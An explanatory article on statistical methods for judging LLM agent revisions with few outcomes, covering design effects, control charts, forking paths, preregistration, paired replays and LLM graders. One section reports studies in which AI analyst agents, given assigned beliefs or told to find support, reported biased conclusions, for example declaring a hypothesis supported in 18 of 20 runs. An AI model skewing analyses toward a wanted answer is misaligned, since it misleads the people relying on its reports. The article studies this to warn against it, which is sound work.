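Trading agents produce outcomes quickly, measured in dollars, but they all trade in the same market at the same time. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers two fleets over about six months. In the earlier fleet, 3,505 user-funded accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March. The later fleet has had between 500 and 600 agents since June, mostly trading with pretend money at live prices.

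The later fleet included an A/A test, in which accounts running byte-identical prompt templates ended about $3,500 apart. The team now treats any smaller difference between templates as noise. Small shifts in timing mattered too. The team ran three pairs of identical set-ups on schedules 15 minutes apart, and in each pair one set-up made money while the other lost it: +$21 and −$88, +$17 and −$38, and +$9 and −$75.

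Barton and colleagues retracted three earlier findings. One was an apparent advantage from a price lag in a class of contracts, which was actually a timestamp error. The other two were that only one trading style was profitable and that only one edition of the fleet was. Neither held up when the team checked which days each group had traded. A group that happens to trade on good days looks skilful, just as a refund prompt introduced after the January returns rush looks like an improvement.

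The researchers built and operate both fleets, so they have an interest in how the product looks, but the findings are hardly flattering. The later fleet lost about $217,000 in seven weeks, most of it unrealized. Only summaries of that fleet's records are public because the raw data identify users. The $3,500 figure is harder to use because the researchers don't say how many accounts or days it covers. It is a reason to measure one's own noise floor, but it can't be used to estimate the noise floor elsewhere.

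### Counting the outcomes that are really independent

In the earlier fleet, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour on March 1. One turn in the price decided the result of all those purchases, so they were not 1,544 separate tests of the agents' judgment. Barton and colleagues therefore treat each day, rather than each trade, as one observation. When they counted trades, their confidence intervals were about 2.5 times too narrow.

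Statisticians call a group of outcomes with a shared cause a cluster. If n outcomes fall into clusters of m each, the variance of their average is larger than for independent outcomes by a factor called the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than any two outcomes and 1 if they always agree. The effective sample size, n/D, is the number of independent outcomes that would give as much information as the n clustered ones.

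In the earlier example of five refund incidents with four requests each, the requests in an incident always succeeded or failed together, so ρ was 1 and D was 4. A more realistic value of ρ might be 0.5. In that case, if one request from an incident fails, another from that incident fails 65% of the time instead of the usual 30%. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 20 outcomes give as much information as 20/2.5 = 8 independent ones.

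With eight effective outcomes, the standard error of the weekly rate is √(0.21/8), or about 16 points instead of 10. Two weeks have to differ by nine successes instead of six before the difference is significant, so an increase from 10 successes to 18 would not be significant.

Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the information in a large cluster of outcomes. The later trading fleet closed 6,400 positions in 47 days, about 136 a day. Intervals 2.5 times too narrow mean a design effect of 2.5², or about 6, so those positions carried roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones. If every day was equally busy, a within-day correlation of 0.04 is enough to produce that effect. The design effect is smaller when fewer trades share a day. At the same correlation, 20 trades made on one day would carry about as much information as 11 or 12 independent ones.

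The right unit is the smallest one whose outcomes don't share causes with those of its neighbours. For the shop this may be the incident, the customer or the product batch, or the day if an outage at the provider can spoil a whole day's work. A handful of clusters is too few to estimate ρ well, but the developer can avoid estimating it by comparing weeks in which the scaffold didn't change. If the standard deviation between weeks would be 10 points with independent outcomes but is actually 16, the design effect is about (16/10)², or roughly 2.5, including any calendar effects. If there is too little history for this comparison, the cautious choice is to count each incident as one outcome.

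### Telling drift from ordinary variation

Once the developer knows how much unchanged weeks vary, a control chart can show when a week falls outside the usual range. The chart, which Walter Shewhart invented for manufacturing, has one point per period, a centre line at the long-run average, and limits three standard errors above and below that line. More than 99% of the points from a stable process usually fall inside the limits (Wheeler, Davis and Brilli, 2018, *The Aggregate Point Rule for Identifying Shifts*). Points inside the limits need no response, and reacting to them, for instance by changing a threshold after each result, only adds variation.

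For 20 independent requests a week and a long-run rate of 70%, the limits are

0.70 ± 3 × √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or 39% and 101%

The chart signals when the agent settles 7 or fewer of the 20 requests correctly. If nothing has changed, this happens about once in 780 weeks, or 15 years. The upper limit is above 100%, so no single week can signal an improvement. With the clustering in the example above, the lower limit falls to 21% and the chart signals only at 4 or fewer. A developer who kept the old limit would get a false alarm roughly once a year.

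The 70% average is an estimate. After ten unchanged weeks, it still has a standard error of about 3 points, and if it is too high or too low, both limits are too.

The Shewhart chart is good at catching sudden collapses but poor at catching small, lasting declines, because it uses only one week's results at a time. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far successes fall below the expected number minus an allowance. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the usual allowance as half the shift one wants to catch quickly. For a 10-point drop, which is two successes a week, the allowance is one. With 14 successes expected, the developer adds 13 minus the actual number to the total each week, and resets the total to zero if it goes negative.

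Suppose the next six weeks bring 12, 11, 13, 10, 12 and 9 successes. The total goes 1, 3, 3, 6, 7, 11. With an alarm at any total above 10, the chart signals in the sixth week, although no week came near the Shewhart limit of 7. Without the reset at zero, a long run of good weeks would push the total far below zero and hide a later decline. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, found this fault in a chart that surgeons commonly use to track their patients' death rates.

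The table shows how many outcomes each chart needs, on average, to detect a lasting drop in the refund agent's true success rate. The Shewhart figures are exact for independent outcomes in weekly batches of 20. The CUSUM figures are approximate because they are converted from the software maker JMP's table of average waiting times, which assumes bell-shaped data.

| True rate falls from 70% to | Outcomes needed, Shewhart | Outcomes needed, CUSUM |
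|---|---|---|
| 65% | 3,300 | 760 |
| 60% | 950 | 210 |
| 50% | 150 | 80 |
| 40% | 50 | 50 |

The CUSUM takes about ten weeks to detect a 10-point drop, and the Shewhart chart takes almost a year. Neither is much help with a 5-point drop, which even the CUSUM takes about nine months to detect. All these times would be longer with a design effect of 2.5.

A small shop may accept more false alarms to detect changes sooner. JMP's settings produce one false alarm in about 465 weeks when the chart is set to detect changes in both directions. If the refund developer lowers the alarm threshold to a total of 7, the chart detects a 10-point drop after about 135 outcomes instead of 210. It then gives a false alarm about every two years, which is little trouble if an alarm only leads someone to read the week's failures.

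The developer can also update the CUSUM after every request instead of every week. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, use this form to monitor hospital care. If c₀ is the normal failure rate and c₁ the lowest unacceptable one, each failure adds log(c₁/c₀) to the total and each success adds log((1 − c₁)/(1 − c₀)). For failure rates of 30% and 50%, a failure adds 0.51 and a success subtracts 0.34.

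The method sets the alarm limit by simulating many sequences in which nothing has changed and recording the highest total in each. The limit for a 5% chance of a false alarm is the value that only 5% of those peaks exceed. This kept false alarms close to the chosen rate in most cases. But the smallest hospitals in the study had only about seven relevant cases a year, which was too little data for the method to detect most simulated declines.

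An alarm limit also has to suit the model behind the agent. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests drift detectors on conversations with deliberately introduced drift. The researchers set the detection rules on one model and applied them unchanged to two others. A CUSUM caught the drift in 6 of 18 conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 and 16, but raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. When a provider replaces the model, the developer needs a new record of unchanged weeks before relying on the chart's alarms again.

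## Choices made while reading the record

Developers often decide what to count after seeing the results, although the calculations so far assume that they decided beforehand. Suppose the refund developer adds a paragraph about damaged goods, and the candidate and the incumbent then each settle 14 of 20 requests correctly. The candidate gets all five damaged-goods requests right, and the incumbent gets only two of five. Since the new paragraph was about damaged goods, the developer compares those requests and concludes that it worked. The candidate does worse on the other requests, with 9 of 15 right against the incumbent's 12, but the developer puts that down to chance. If the candidate had done no better on damaged goods but had a higher total, the developer would have compared totals, since clearer instructions might well help everywhere.

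Either comparison is sensible, and the developer makes only one. But because the developer chooses which one while reading the record, an ineffective revision has two chances to look successful.

Gelman and Loken (2013) describe this problem in *The garden of forking paths*. Forking paths are the analyses that someone would have done had the data looked different, and they make the nominal error rate lower than the actual one. A P value takes into account all the results that could have occurred if the revision did nothing, so it depends on what the developer would have done with each of them. If a different record would have led the developer to a different comparison that falsely showed success, that record also counts towards the error rate.

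Gelman and Loken distinguish four procedures, where y is the data, T is the test, and φ is all the choices that go into the test, such as which cases to exclude.

- T(y): only one test is possible.
- T(y; φ): several tests are possible, and the analyst fixes the choices before seeing the data.
- T(y; φ(y)): the analyst runs one test, but the choices depend on the data.
- T(y; φ_best(y)): the analyst runs many tests and reports the best, which is often called fishing or p-hacking.

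A P value is valid only if the analyst would have made the same choices whatever the data. People who are told that their result may come from forking paths tend to think they are being accused of fishing, and they reply, truthfully, that they ran only one test. That answers the charge of fishing, but it doesn't show that they would have made the same choices with different data.

Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who relies on P values has to consider what the analyst would have done with other data. They accept that this sounds unfair, since one might object that nobody can know. They point to two studies of how women's behaviour changes over the menstrual cycle, published in the same psychology journal in 2013. One compared days 6–14 with all other days, while the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Both found significant results. The first team described its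 choice of days as standard practice, but if standard practice allows both choices, it doesn't settle the analysis in advance.

### Forks in an agent's log

A developer reading an agent's log has at least as many choices to make, starting with which outcome counts as a success. A refund might count if the shop paid the right amount, if the customer stopped complaining, or if no member of staff had to step in. If a language model judges the outcomes, the developer also has to choose its prompt and settings. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) points out that these choices shape the data themselves, and that the resulting errors add to those from ordinary flexibility in analysis.

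The analyst also chooses the time window. Counting can start when the candidate goes live or a few days later, and it can stop on Friday or after the late complaints have arrived. The analyst can count all users, only new customers, or everyone except one customer with an unusual number of returns. How the analyst handles untidy records matters too. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six language models analyse the same government appointment records, with 480 attempts in all. Runs with identical settings gave different estimates, mostly because they differed in how they sorted records, what they did with missing values, and which records they included. With an agent's log, the analyst has to make a similar choice about whether to count a retried request once or twice.

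Excusing failures as outages is especially risky because it feels like routine data cleaning. Suppose four of the week's 20 requests arrived while the provider's servers were slow, and the slowness made no difference to the results. The developer removes the failures among those four and keeps the successes. An agent with a true success rate of 70% will then appear to succeed about 74% of the time. If the developer does this only for the candidate, whose failures get more attention, the candidate starts with a four-point advantage. The safe rule is to drop every request from the outage, successes and failures alike, for both versions.

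The developer also chooses which trace to read first and what to blame for the failure. A developer who happens to start with a failed order lookup will probably blame the tool, while one who starts with a muddled reply will probably blame the prompt. The diagnosis affects which revision the developer proposes, but it doesn't distort a later test on new requests unless the developer also uses it to decide what that test will count.

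### From 5% to 37%

A few such choices can make a test unreliable. Suppose a revision has no effect, and the developer's test wrongly reports an improvement 5% of the time. New and returning customers each send half the requests. If the developer reads the log and then tests whichever group looks most promising (new customers, returning customers, or everyone), the chance of wrongly reporting an improvement rises above 5%.

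The two halves are independent, so the chance that at least one of them passes the test is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. In another 1.3% of cases, neither half passes but the full group does, assuming the samples are large enough for the normal approximation. The error rate is therefore about 11%. If the developer would also accept either more correct settlements or faster replies as an improvement, and the two are unrelated, there are two chances at 11%, and the error rate rises to 1 − 0.89² ≈ 21%. If the developer would also accept either the first fortnight or the second as the window, there are four chances, and the rate rises to 1 − 0.89⁴ ≈ 37%.

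| Choices left open | Possible comparisons | False improvements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% |
| Which customers | 3 | 11% |
| Which customers, which measure | 6 | 21% |
| Which customers, which measure, which fortnight | 12 | 37% |

The developer still runs only one test. The 37% error rate applies when the developer always spots the most favourable of the twelve comparisons, so someone who follows the log less closely will usually have an error rate between 5% and 37%.

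Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, ran the best-known simulation of this kind. They coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for decisions an analyst can make either way. They generated 15,000 experiments with no real effect and 20 observations per group, then allowed four common liberties. Choosing between two related measures or their average produced a false positive 9.5% of the time. The rate was 7.7% for adding ten observations per group if the first test was not significant, 11.7% for adjusting for gender in different ways, and 12.6% for running three conditions with the option to leave one out. Combining the first two liberties raised the rate to 14.4%, adding the third raised it to 30.9%, and using all four raised it to 60.7%.

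Even with a stricter cut-off of 0.01, the false-positive rate with all four liberties was 21.5%. Simmons and colleagues counted a false positive whenever any of the available analyses was significant, so these rates apply to a researcher who always finds a significant analysis if there is one. But the study left out other common liberties, such as excluding some observations.

They also used these liberties in a real experiment with 20 students. Those who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than those who heard a different song (P = 0.040).

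### Many analysts, one dataset

In a many-analyst study, independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes the most famous one, in which 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes two larger studies. In one, 73 teams disagreed about whether immigration raises or lowers support for social policy. In the other, the results of 164 finance teams differed by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis.

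Developers increasingly ask a language model to read the logs, but AI analysts can reach different results from the same data. Gao and Xiao gave 150 AI agents the same ten years of trading data and six hypotheses to test. The middle half of the agents' estimates of growth in trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Whether the agent measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points.

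Written reviews by other AI agents barely narrowed the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports did narrow it, but largely because the agents copied those reports. A developer therefore learns little when a second agent agrees with a first agent's diagnosis after being shown it.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether an agent's prior beliefs affect its conclusions. They assigned some agents a pro-immigration view and others the opposite view, and asked all of them to analyse the immigration data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, seeing the results of earlier rounds, then chose one of the 100 models to report. The two groups reported conclusions that matched their assigned beliefs, and the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views. When the researchers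 shuffled the immigration figures so that no real relationship remained, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

The gap was close to zero in the first round. It grew as the agents used each round's results to decide what to try next, and grew again when they picked a final model. A developer who keeps returning to the same log works in much the same way. Little of this was visible in the finished reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of them, and most of the human reviewers passed 31 of the 40 they checked.

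Other evidence suggests that a belief alone does less. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave agents an anti-immigration belief on the same question and found no detectable change in their estimates. The two studies used different AI models. They also measured different things, because Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the statistical models that each agent ran, which leaves out the effect of choosing one to report. In about 5,000 runs on three other datasets, Bertran and colleagues found that belief had a modest effect and instructions to look for support had a large one. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most sceptical. Removing the runs that failed an automated audit narrowed this difference but did not eliminate it.

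Alizadeh and colleagues saw the same thing in Claude Code. When they asked it to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, its estimates hardly changed, but the number of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20. (For another agent, Codex, it rose only from 3 to 5.) They attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules, since 12 of the 20 plans didn't specify what would count as support. But at least six of the eight runs with a rule must also have declared support, since 18 runs did in total. A rule gives little protection if it is written by an analyst who wants a certain answer. A developer should therefore avoid asking an agent to "find evidence that the new prompt helped", and should supply the rule rather than let the agent write it.

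### Writing the plan first

Preregistration means committing to a hypothesis, a method and an analysis before collecting the data. For the shop, a few lines are enough:

> From Monday, a coin toss decides which version handles each refund request, until each version has handled 20. A request is a success if the customer received exactly what the policy allows, as judged by a staff member who doesn't know which version handled it. Requests that arrive during an outage on the provider's status page don't count, whatever their result. The new paragraph stays if the version containing it has at least six more successes than the other. Results for damaged goods alone may suggest ideas but don't affect this decision.

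*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists further details that matter when a language model is involved: the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the rules for retries, and the treatment of answers the software can't read. A plan should also record how many prompts the developer tried before choosing the final one. It can allow for changes if it states them in advance, such as extending the test by a week if an outage lasts longer than a day.

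A plan protects against choosing an analysis for its result only if the plan is made before the data exist. Researchers who study language models can try an analysis on a model before "preregistering" it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a procedure and then running it on the next suitable model to be released. They tested this on two tasks where the true answer was known. In about 73% of cases where a set-up had produced a false result on one model, it did not do so on the next.

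The refund developer gets this protection automatically, because next week's requests haven't arrived yet. But the other 27% of false results remained, presumably because some prompts push most models in the same direction. Fresh data remove the effect of luck but don't correct a biased measure, such as one that counts silent customers as satisfied.

Plans also tend to leave room for extra analyses. In Alizadeh and colleagues' comparison, human teams ran 1.8 times as many models as their plans implied, and Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many. Extra analyses do no harm if the one that will decide the result is specified in the plan.

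### Reporting every reasonable definition

When nobody wrote a plan, or several definitions are equally good, a developer can run a multiverse analysis, which tries every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. In the example above, the developer would show all twelve comparisons. If the candidate leads by a similar margin in most of them, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of definition. Readers can also see if it leads only in reply speed for new customers in the second fortnight.

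The twelve results aren't independent, because many of them share the same requests, so one lucky fortnight can raise half of them together. A multiverse analysis shows how much a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices, and the noise from having few outcomes adds further uncertainty.

A few selected results can't establish that a finding is robust. Vaccaro measured how strongly an irrelevant number sways language models' estimates, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. The effects ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could easily have found three models that agreed in either direction. When Gao and Xiao ran multiverse analyses of ten published management studies, the direction of the effects mostly held, but their significance often did not. In two of the ten, no valid version of the analysis gave a significant result in the published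 direction. Five of the papers contained claims of robustness that their own data didn't support.

The analyst still has to decide which definitions are reasonable. Adding unreasonable ones can make a sound result look fragile, and leaving out awkward ones can hide a result's fragility. Gao and Xiao had one agent list the options and another reject the invalid ones before anyone had seen an estimate. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", which is twice the share of acceptable analyses that come out at least as far to one side as the reported one. A small value marks a result as unusual, but a small team can't make much use of it, because with twelve comparisons even the most extreme has an m-value of 2 × 1/12, or about 0.17.

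### Exploring on one week, testing on the next

The simplest remedy is to use different outcomes for finding an idea and for testing it. Suppose the shop gets four requests a week in each of five categories, and the agent's true success rate is 70% in all of them. The developer rewrites the prompt for the week's worst category. On average, that category's observed success rate is only 43%, because the developer picked it for being low. The following week it will average 70% again even if the rewrite did nothing. A developer who uses the first week as the "before" figure will therefore see an apparent gain of 27 points on average. To measure the rewrite's effect, the developer needs results from both versions on new requests in that category.

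Gelman and Loken describe a study in which Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a large, significant link between political attitudes and visual perception. Before publishing, they checked the result by repeating the study on a large new sample, with every decision fixed in advance. The repeat had a better than 99% chance of detecting the link if the first estimate was right, but it gave a P value of 0.59.

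A serious objection to this discipline is that people find faults by exploring. In Microsoft's example, the developer opened a trace and found that the travel agent was skipping its budget tool. Nobody would have planned that check in advance. Gelman and Loken likewise write that for most of their own projects preregistration "hardly seems possible", because their most important hypotheses came from looking at the data.

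Their answer, and Vaccaro's, is to use exploration to find ideas but not to confirm them. The developer can read traces and slice the log however they like, and follow any hunch. A trace can show some things by itself, such as whether the agent called the tool in that case. It can't show how often the fault occurs or whether the new prompt does better overall, because the developer went looking for that trace or stopped at it for a reason.

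With live outcomes, using separate requests to find and test an idea adds delay more than it reduces the available data, since last week's requests can supply the idea and next week's can test it. The delay matters more if a team's requests or model may have changed by then. The test may also be too weak to confirm a good idea. With only 20 outcomes per version, a fix that raises the success rate by 10 percentage points will usually fail the six-success rule.

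## Setting up a comparison when outcomes are few

The number of outcomes a comparison needs depends mainly on how small an improvement the developer wants to detect. Suppose two versions have true success rates p₁ and p₂, and each handles its own n independent requests. For 80% power at the usual 0.05 cut-off,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the cut-off and the 0.84 from the power. The table applies the formula to the refund agent, with its 20 requests a week split evenly between the two versions.

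| True rate rises from 70% to | Outcomes per version | Weeks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1,250 | 125 |
| 80% | 290 | 29 |
| 85% | 120 | 12 |
| 90% | 60 | 6 |

A quarter brings about 240 outcomes, or 120 per version, which is enough to detect a gain of about 15 points. Few single revisions to a working agent improve it that much. If requests come in clusters with a design effect of 2.5, as in the earlier example, even a 15-point gain takes 30 weeks to detect. The formula assumes that the developer fixes n in advance and tests once, so a developer who checks repeatedly needs a stricter threshold.

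Jarmak advises deciding before the test what the smallest improvement worth making a change for would be, and giving no verdict if the test can't detect an improvement that small. For the shop, that rules out testing most 5-point revisions on their own. The developer can combine several revisions into one candidate, which may produce a larger effect but won't show which revision caused it. The other option is to learn more from each outcome.

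### Running both versions at the same time

The easiest improvement is to assign live requests to the two versions at random over the same period. This removes errors that the table doesn't include, but it doesn't reduce the ordinary noise in the table.

Suppose the January returns rush lowers the agent's true success rate by 6 points, and the developer introduces a revision that has no effect just as the rush ends. Comparing 120 outcomes from before the change with 120 from after will show a significant "improvement" about 17% of the time, instead of the 2.5% expected by chance. With 1,200 outcomes on each side, this happens nearly 90% of the time, because the seasonal difference is easier to detect in a larger sample. If both versions run throughout, each handles a similar share of the rush, so its effect on the comparison cancels out.

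Assigning each request by coin toss can split 20 requests 14 to 6, which makes the comparison's variance about 19% larger than an even split would. The developer can avoid this by shuffling assignments in blocks of four, with two requests for each version. If customers write more than once, the developer should randomize customers instead of requests and count each customer once. Each customer should stay with the version they first met, since a result that follows contact with both versions can't be attributed to either one.

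The versions also must not affect each other. For instance, if both write to the same memory, the incumbent may learn from the candidate's cases. Two trading agents can run in separate accounts, and comparing them day by day removes price movements that affect both equally. But if their orders are large enough to move the price, each agent still changes the other's results.

### Replaying stored cases

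A developer can also replay the same stored requests through both versions, so that much of the variation in difficulty between requests cancels out. Suppose the shop replays 100 requests for which staff have already established the right answer.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 66 | 4 |
| Incumbent wrong | 14 | 16 |

A developer runs both versions on the same 100 requests, and the incumbent gets 70 right and the candidate 80. The versions agree on 82 requests, which don't help to show which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the other 18. The candidate alone is right on 14 of those, and the incumbent alone on 4. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of 4 or fewer heads in 18 tosses is 1.5%, and doubling it to cover both directions gives an exact P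 value of 0.031. Treating the results as two unrelated samples of 100 would have given a P value of about 0.10.

The exact test is too cautious for small samples. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found that with 10 to 30 pairs and a nominal error rate of 5%, its average error rate was only 0.9%, which reduces its power. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact P value. Here that probability is 0.012, so the mid-p value is 0.019. In theory the mid-p version can exceed its nominal error rate, but it never did in the 9,595 scenarios they calculated. In one of their examples, a study of 21 children before and after a transplant, seven changed in one direction and one in the other. The exact P value was 0.070 and the mid-p value was 0.039.

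The number of disagreements also determines what a replay can detect. With four or fewer, even a clean sweep isn't significant by the mid-p test, while five out of five gives P = 0.031. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within their authority, has only 45 scenarios per comparison and therefore reports the test's sensitivity by the number of disagreements. To plan a replay, let d be the expected share of requests on which the versions disagree and δ the difference in their success rates. The number of stored requests needed is

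N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

If the two versions disagree on 18% of requests and the gain is 10 points, the developer needs about 133 stored requests, compared with 290 live outcomes per version for separate samples. Pairing reduces the required sample by a larger factor when a revision changes fewer outcomes. If a revision fixes 7.5% of requests and breaks 2.5%, the developer needs about 306 stored requests to detect the 5-point gain, instead of 1,250 live outcomes per version. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared the two designs on 40 pairs of model results and found that pairing cut the required sample by a median factor of 2.15.

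Kotawala also warns about the common shortcut of taking the sample size from a calculator for unrelated samples and multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the versions' results. With three of the five tools and formulas checked, this gives about half the required sample size. In one example it gave 515 instead of 1,028.

Replays are fast enough for a team to reject many bad ideas before they reach customers. Microsoft's *How to test agent experience changes without shipping them* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to find a command-line tool while upgrading a project. The team intercepted the agent's requests for documentation and returned edited pages. A tip recommending the tool had no effect in any run, even after the team moved and reworded it. A warning that the agent's own plan would break the build worked in all five runs. If five runs with the tip had all failed,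 the difference would have a P value of 0.008, so a handful of runs can be enough to detect a change that reverses the agent's behaviour. Most of the dozen or so other ideas failed. Removing links to a competing guide, for example, cut the agent's score for correct dependencies from 34 out of 50 to 18.

The two versions must start from the same state. Jarmak withdrew one planned comparison because one version received a transformed copy of the code while the other received the original, under the same task name. Single replays are also noisy. In another of Jarmak's tests, one configuration led by 0.054 across five tasks, mostly because it led by 0.300 on one of them. After three runs per configuration, the overall lead was 0.0035, and the lead on that task had disappeared.

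The stored requests should be a random sample of past ones. Developers tend to save failures, but some of those were bad luck, so replaying only failures favours any candidate. In the earlier replay example, the unchanged agent would get one of an average week's six failures right on a second try. If the developer had changed the prompt, that success would look like a fix.

### What a replay leaves out

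Replaying stored cases through a candidate scaffold works for decisions the agent makes from a fixed file, such as whether an order qualifies for a refund. It doesn't work for conversations the agent steers, because the record contains only the customer's replies to the incumbent scaffold. If the candidate asks a different question, the record has no answer to it.

When live outcomes are few, developers often add simulated conversations in which a language model plays the customer. These simulated customers tend to be too helpful. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), they often supply a name, email address, order number and date at once, where a real customer might give only a first name. In that study, agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated ones. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya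 and colleagues, 2026) found that success rates on retail tasks varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. A bias that affects both versions of an agent equally might cancel out in a comparison. But a revision that helps the agent deal with vague customers will show little benefit if the simulated ones are never vague.

Customers also adapt to the agent they use, for example by writing shorter messages to one that understands them. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that, because of this, comparing agents on the same stored prompts may not predict the result of a live A/B test.

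Market prices raise a similar problem. A developer can replay last month's prices, but they include the market's reaction to the orders traders actually placed, not to those the candidate would have placed. The model may also have learned that month's price movements from its training data. And all the trades in the replay come from the same month, however many the candidate makes.

### Adjusting for difficult cases

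When cases can't be replayed, the developer can still adjust for differences in difficulty. Suppose half of the shop's requests are routine, with a 90% success rate, and half are disputes, with a 50% success rate. The overall rate is 70%, so a single outcome has a variance of 0.21. The average variance within the two groups is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. If the developer compares the versions within each group and averages the two differences, they need about a fifth fewer outcomes.

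That is a modest saving, and a larger one requires a better prediction of which requests are hard. In the earlier replay example, differences between requests made up 0.16 of the 0.21 variance, so a perfect prediction would remove about three quarters of it. The developer must base the prediction on facts settled before the agent acted, such as the order value or the first message, and not on the length of the conversation, which the revision may have changed.

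Past results can also guide which stored cases to run. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use earlier models' records to predict which questions a new model will get right, then pick the most informative questions. Their uncertainty range stays valid even if the predictions are wrong, but poor predictions make it shrink more slowly. On some datasets, picking questions at random worked better than the more complex rules.

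### Faster outcomes

A proxy is a measure the developer uses in place of the real outcome because it arrives sooner or costs less. The shop may need a month to learn whether a refund went to a fraudster, but it can count complaints after three days. Customers who don't complain have usually received the right decision, but a revision that approves doubtful claims will also reduce complaints while paying people who aren't entitled to refunds.

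The proxy therefore has to predict the effects of revisions, not just individual outcomes. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, calls this property trial-level surrogacy and argues that a team can check for it only with a collection of past revisions measured by both the proxy and live outcomes. In 183 tests from the archive of the news site Upworthy, the proxy and the live result were only weakly related, and Schultzberg's decision rule sent every change to a live test. A proxy did better in *A/B Agent* (2026), which covers an agent that proposes strategies for a company's A/B tests. There, a language model's correctness scores had a correlation of 0.74 with live results.

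*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a good way to check a proxy by freezing it and then seeing how well it predicts the results of later A/B tests. A small team will struggle to do this. Noise in the measured effects makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example of a support agent, a true R² of 0.6 (the share of variance in live effects that the proxy explains) appears as 0.24. The refund shop would do worse. If the true effects of its revisions have a standard deviation of 3 points, and it measures each on 120 outcomes per version with a standard error of about 6 points, the same relationship appears as an R² of about 0.12 at best. Each revision would also take a quarter to measure.

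So the shop can use complaints to stop a bad candidate early, but it should wait for the real outcome before adopting one that looks good. Even a team with a proven proxy needs to keep checking it, because once the team adopts revisions on the proxy alone, it no longer sees whether the proxy still works. Schultzberg recommends sending a random share of those revisions to live tests.

### Cheap grades corrected by a few true ones

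A language model that grades the agent's work is also a proxy, but staff can check some of its grades. Its errors bias a comparison most when they differ between versions. Suppose the incumbent's true success rate is 75% and the candidate's is 70%. The grader passes 95% of correct decisions from either version. It also passes 20% of the incumbent's wrong decisions and 50% of the candidate's, because the candidate writes more confidently. The measured success rates will then be about 76.3% for the incumbent and 81.5% for the candidate. The worse version appears to lead by about 5 points, and grading more cases would make that estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

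Prediction-powered inference corrects for this. The developer has the grader score every outcome, has staff check a random subset, and calculates

corrected rate = grader's average on all outcomes + average of (true result − grade) on the checked ones

Suppose one version has handled 240 requests and the grader passes 82% of them. Staff check 60 of these at random and find 42 correct, while the grader had passed 49 of the same 60. The grader overstated the success rate by 7/60, or about 12 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 70%. The developer has to make this correction separately for each version.

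The correction removes the bias, but the gain in precision depends on the squared correlation ρ² between grades and true results. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the number of checked outcomes that would be equally informative on their own, for a form of the method that gives less weight to a poor grader:

effective number = n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

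Here n is the number checked and N the total. If the grader and staff disagreed on nine of the 60 requests, with the grader too generous on eight and too strict on one, ρ² is about 0.4. The 60 checks then give about as much precision as 85 would without the grader. This helps when checking takes a lot of work, but it can't replace missing outcomes. If staff can check all 20 requests each week, the grader adds nothing.

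Arawjo recommends checking at least 15 outcomes per version, and preferably 30, chosen at random and kept separate from any cases used to improve the grader. The grader is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, but not if it is below about 0.2. With few checks, the method can do worse than ignoring the grader, because the developer has to estimate the grader's quality from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for bell-shaped data, the correlation must exceed 1/√(n − 2), or 0.24 for 20 checks, for the method to help. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, reports a test in which a poor predictor raised the number of true labels needed from 35 to 40.

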